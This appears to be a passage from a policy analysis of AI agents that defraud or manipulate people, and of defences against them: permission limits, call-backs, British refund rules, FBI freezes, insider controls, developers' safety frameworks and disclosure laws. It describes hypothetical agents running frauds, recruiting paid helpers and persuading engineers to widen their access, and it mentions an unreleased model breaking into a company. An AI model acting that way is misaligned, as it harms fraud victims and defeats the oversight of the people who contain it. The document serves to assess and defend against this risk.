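Past cases support much of this. In October 2026, attackers broke into Binance's computers and took $6.3 billion in about four hours, while Rimasauskas spent two years getting about a fiftieth as much from Google and Facebook with fake invoices. Islamic State's planners worked on their Indian recruits for 17 months and achieved nothing. A software maintainer refused the change that Mythos 5 was trying to get accepted.

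If one person refuses, the agent can ask another, and it can use the tools of anyone it persuades. The scammers who deceived Shan Hanes didn't need their own access to Heartland's payment system because he had it. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on both what it may do with its messages and what its readers can do. Access control sets rules for which people, systems and powers an agent or a person may reach.

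### What each permission adds

Banning an agent from sending the first message rules out the fake invoice to the dental practice and the search for saboteurs on Telegram, but it doesn't make a popular agent safe. Suppose a level 1 agent with 800 million users cheated one in 10,000 of them out of $10,000 each, and banks recovered a fifth of the money. The loss would be $640 million, not far below the $800 million a year estimated for the largest level 2 agent. The developer could at least look for the fraud, since every conversation would pass through its own service. The ban would also stop an assistant from emailing plumbers for quotes, reminding patients about appointments or chasing an unpaid bill.

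The number of conversations has the largest effect on the estimate, because losses grow almost in proportion to it until victims, accounts or money mules run short. Most assistants that work for one person need only a few conversations. An assistant capped at 50 strangers a day could start about 18,000 conversations a year. If it used them all for fraud, it would cost people about $29,000 at the middle estimate of $1.60 per conversation. A cap on each assistant does much less if a fault in the underlying model makes every copy misbehave. A million assistants within the cap could start 18 billion conversations a year, almost 15 times as many as the largest agent in the estimate. Only a cap on all the copies together would prevent that, and it would cut off honest users too.

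Limits on message length and speed would make an AI less persuasive in an argument. When held to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. But fraud rarely needs long messages, and in the trial by Gressel and colleagues the AI won more trust than human operators even though software delayed its replies by a few minutes. The limits would also make an AI nearly useless for explaining a contract or drafting a report, because a 294-word answer would take almost nine minutes to arrive at the debaters' pace.

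An agent without memory across sessions would struggle with romance-baiting, because it would forget the victim's job and the story it told yesterday. If it split a job into errands for different workers, it also couldn't combine their reports. However, switching off memory achieves little if the agent can reread a chat that stays open for months. Useful work would suffer too, since a tutor could not remember what a pupil found hard last week. Forgetting can also make an assistant less safe, because it can't connect a worrying question today with the despair the same person described a few days ago.

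Personal data makes some frauds more effective and others possible. Personalising phishing emails raised clicks at the German university by less than a factor of three. For a false invoice, one bookkeeper's inbox could help the agent more than thousands of public profiles. An email assistant needs access to the inbox, but an assistant that looks for a plumber needs only a postcode and the boiler's model.

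Posing as human matters most when the deception depends on who the agent claims to be. A message labelled as AI-written can't pass for a note from the builder or from a woman on a dating app. A label does less against ordinary argument. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling policy messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Being honest about being an AI interferes very little with useful work, although some plumbers would ignore an AI's email and role-play apps would have to interrupt the story. Telling a model to be honest is weak protection, because whoever runs it can tell it to do the opposite, as the dating-app studio did.

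An agent that can make payments can hire people who have no other reason to help, and can first win their trust with a small fee. At RentAHuman's median pay of $25, an agent could buy 40 errands for $1,000, so a spending limit that allows ordinary errands would also allow some harmful ones. An assistant without money could still find a plumber and leave its user to pay the deposit, which takes a minute. Denying agents access to money is therefore a small inconvenience for most users, but a larger one for a company that wants an agent to run a shop unattended.

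A developer can narrow most of these permissions without removing them, though each narrower limit leaves a gap.

| Permission | Narrower limit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conversations | The agent writes only to people its user names | A user who names the victims |
| Conversations at once | A daily cap on new strangers | Many copies that each stay under the cap |
| Length and speed | Short messages to strangers only | Fraud that needs only a few lines |
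| Memory | Separate memory for each task | One long deception of one person |
| Personal data | Only the files a task needs | Whatever the recipient reveals |
| Posing as human | A label added by the messaging service | Accounts opened in a real person's name |
| Payment | The user approves each new recipient | Errands that look harmless to the user |

### Checks before money leaves

An agent's owner can remove the limits on it, so the people who receive its messages need defences as well. The simplest is a call-back, in which the payer telephones a known number before acting on new bank details. The evidence for call-backs comes from individual cases rather than trials. A call to the real supplier would very probably have saved the Singapore firm from its $42.3 million mistake. The check takes little effort, because the dental practice needs to call only when a supplier's details change.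 It doesn't help victims of investment fraud, because they would be calling the person who is cheating them.

Requiring two people to approve a payment works only if they judge it independently. Suppose each approver would wrongly accept one false request in ten. Two independent checks would let through one in a hundred, but the rate stays at one in ten if the second approver trusts the first. Approval wasn't independent at Heartland, where the approvers worked for Hanes, or at Pathé, where both executives believed the same emails.

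Delaying a payment gives someone time to notice fraud. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Such a hold would have covered the four days the Singapore firm took to discover the theft. It would have helped less with Hanes, who kept sending money for more than five weeks. Delays can also disrupt honest payments, such as the deposit on a house. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that tighter fraud controls had made some British payments slower or more awkward, but it found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses.

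### Britain's refund rules

The regulator commissioned that evaluation mainly to study a rule that gives banks a financial reason to look for fraud. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money pays half, so it now loses money when a money mule uses one of its accounts. Firms may deduct up to £100 from a claim and can refuse one if the customer was careless enough, for example by ignoring a relevant warning.

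In the rule's first year, the average monthly value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Scam payments fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month, although small ones increased again in the spring and summer of 2025. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Frontier Economics therefore puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, and considers this estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

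The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics credits the rule with at least part of the fall because firms said it had influenced them, and because the firms with the highest fraud rates improved most. The second reason is weak evidence, since a firm with an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year anyway.

UK Finance's figures, by contrast, show losses rising in 2025. Both sets of figures can be right, because UK Finance counts a case when a bank closes the claim, while the evaluation counts it on the day of the payment. Victims of investment fraud often take a long time to realise what has happened, so many of the cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rule took effect. For the same reason, the evaluation can't yet show whether the rule reduces slow frauds, which would suit a patient agent best.

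Published refund rates also differ depending on what they count. Across all the scams in the evaluation, the share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. For claims the rule covers, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* gives 97 per cent. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* gives 88 per cent of the money lost. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives the same share for the whole period up to March 2026, by which time victims had received £316 million.

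The gap between 65 per cent and the higher figures matters for romance-baiting because the rule excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and usually excludes transfers between a person's own accounts. Both are common steps towards a fake investment, and some fraud may have moved to these payments. UK Finance (2026) also objects that only banks refund victims, although most scams start online or by phone, so the firms that carry the first message have less reason to stop it. Refunds would also not deter an agent that only wanted to destroy wealth.

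### Freezing transfers and warning victims

In the United States, the FBI tries to have the money frozen before it is lost. According to the FBI, its recovery team checks whether a reported transfer meets its criteria, then asks a contact at the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has already moved on, the team can ask the next bank to freeze it. In 2025 the team froze $507 million in American accounts and $172 million abroad, out of $1.16 billion at stake.

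An official request can get an answer from a bank that a victim's lawyers can't reach, as one case that August shows. House buyers had wired more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. They reported the fraud to their own bank, and their real lawyers tried without success to reach the receiving bank. After the FBI contacted the receiving bank, it confirmed that the full sum was still there and on hold.

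But the team took on only 3,900 incidents, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the year's fraud complaints. In the 642 that involved people aged 60 or over, it froze about half of the money. Only 64 of these concerned investment fraud, even though it causes the largest losses. Victims of investment fraud tend to find out too late, and many have paid in cryptocurrency.

Operation Level Up tries to reach these victims while they are still paying. Since January 2024, FBI and Secret Service agents have looked for people caught in fake cryptocurrency investments and told them about the fraud. By the time of the FBI's report on 2025, they had warned more than 8,000 people, including a woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. They estimate that the warnings saved more than $500 million in total and $226 million in 2025 alone, or about $60,000 per person warned that year.

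The savings are uncertain because nobody can observe what these people would have sent without the warning. They also equal only about 3 per cent of the losses reported for this kind of fraud in 2025. Still, most of the people warned did not know they were being cheated, which suggests that an outsider can sometimes help after a victim's own vigilance has failed. But the victim has to believe the outsider. Fraudsters already pose as people who can recover lost money, and an agent could tell its victims in advance that anyone who calls claiming to be from the FBI is a fake.

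### Checks on people who hire and people who are hired

A site like RentAHuman could verify its customers' identities and screen the tasks they post. Identity checks would give the police a person to question when a task turned out to be part of a crime. They would not stop a well-funded agent, which could pay someone to let it use their identity. Honest customers would also lose some privacy and time.

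Task screening worked well in Mehta and Deshkumar's test, though only on tasks the researchers had already seen. A site could compare all of a customer's tasks to catch a job split into errands, but an agent could spread the errands over several accounts or sites.

Employers can fail to identify even the people they hire. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote computing jobs by deception and earn money for its weapons programme. The FBI identified dozens of victim companies from complaints, and saw some of these workers use their access to copy company data. A text-only agent couldn't attend a video interview, but it could apply for such a job with a person who would attend the interview.

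### Why an organisation's own staff count

An agent inside a company already talks to real employees, so it doesn't need to plant one. Engineers at an AI developer can run programs, change what the agent is allowed to access and copy the model. Staff are also likely to trust the agent more than a stranger, because its answers are usually right, as with Oberman's driver and the directions.

The agent can therefore act through its readers to do anything that one of them can do alone, so the rules about employees' access are part of its containment. If a company limits an AI to text but lets any engineer lift that limit, the AI can get it lifted by persuading one engineer.

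Some developers plan for this in part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) recommends strong internal controls once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Companies would then probably need to restrict or monitor even their most privileged technical staff and their chief executive, so that no insider could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise to follow all of its recommendations if competitors don't. Its own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

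For models with dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) suggests measures such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access. The company thinks its ordinary background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to deal with employees who might misuse a model.

Background checks are designed to find disloyal people, so they can miss a loyal person whom an agent has persuaded to act for it. An honest engineer might widen an agent's internet access because the agent plausibly claims that a test keeps failing without it. A second approver would help if that person looked at the test directly instead of reading the agent's explanation. Requiring a second approval for every command would halt work, so it makes most sense for a few actions, such as connecting the agent to new systems, giving it money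 or copying the model.

Organisations that merely use an AI face the same problem on a smaller scale whenever one employee can both change a supplier's bank details and release the payment.

### How developers' safety frameworks treat manipulation

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do about them. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 17 April 2026, includes a level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably add to severe harm. The company would then have to prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. The company calls the level exploratory and expects it may change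 a great deal.

Google DeepMind recommends less security for a model capable of harmful manipulation than for one that can automate AI research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. The record of fraud only partly supports this. British banks have adapted, but reported American fraud losses rose fivefold in five years.

Google DeepMind (2026) checks whether a model is near the level by measuring how often it tries to manipulate people and how well this works, using experiments like the one by Akbulut and colleagues. The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. An agent with harmful aims of its own would fall under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns its ability to get around basic oversight. Neither level directly measures how well an AI acting for itself could recruit people.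 A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The reason may be that fraud and propaganda are old and usually work slowly, but some harms from persuasion, such as a death after blackmail, cannot be remedied.

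Critics noticed the removal at the time. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, who thought OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach".

A year later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a document written for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it as a key risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The document is meant to satisfy California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the EU code names the same four risks. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI therefore seems to have returned manipulation to its published risk assessments because of legal requirements, without restoring it to its main policy.

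Even then, much of the damage described here may be too small to count as a systemic risk under OpenAI's framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The largest fraud agent in the estimate takes about $800 million a year from roughly 100,000 people, but none of its individual thefts would come close to that threshold. The definition suits explosions and cyberattacks better than harm spread across many separate incidents.

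OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which does not mention persuasion. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the reasons were the hacking ability of an upcoming model and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by an unreleased model.

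Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for persuasion. However, where AI systems have wide access and could sabotage important work, Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users. This addresses the problem of an agent with its own aims more directly than a misuse threshold would. But the recommendation focuses on sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe, so it would not cover an agent that only defrauded people.

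### What the law requires an AI to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design conversational AI so that users know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

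American rules depend on the state:

- **California, since 2019.** Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- **California, since January 2026.** Companion chatbots must identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person might think they were human. Users known to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours.
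- **New York, since November 2025.** AI companions must disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues.
- **Utah, since 2024.** A business that uses AI to deal with consumers must admit it when someone clearly asks.

These laws leave gaps that a text-only agent could use. California's older law covers sales and votes, so it would not obviously apply to an agent that posed as a teenager and urged another teenager to attack someone. The companion laws cover apps designed for relationships, so they would not apply to a fraudulent email about a builder's bank details, although fraud laws already prohibit such an email whether a person or an AI writes it.

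Disclosure laws also do little to deter people who are already breaking other laws, and someone who runs a downloadable model can hide that it is an AI without any AI company noticing. The laws are more useful against businesses that need app stores, advertisers and payment companies. Those companies could drop an app for hiding its use of AI before anyone has proved that a customer lost money.
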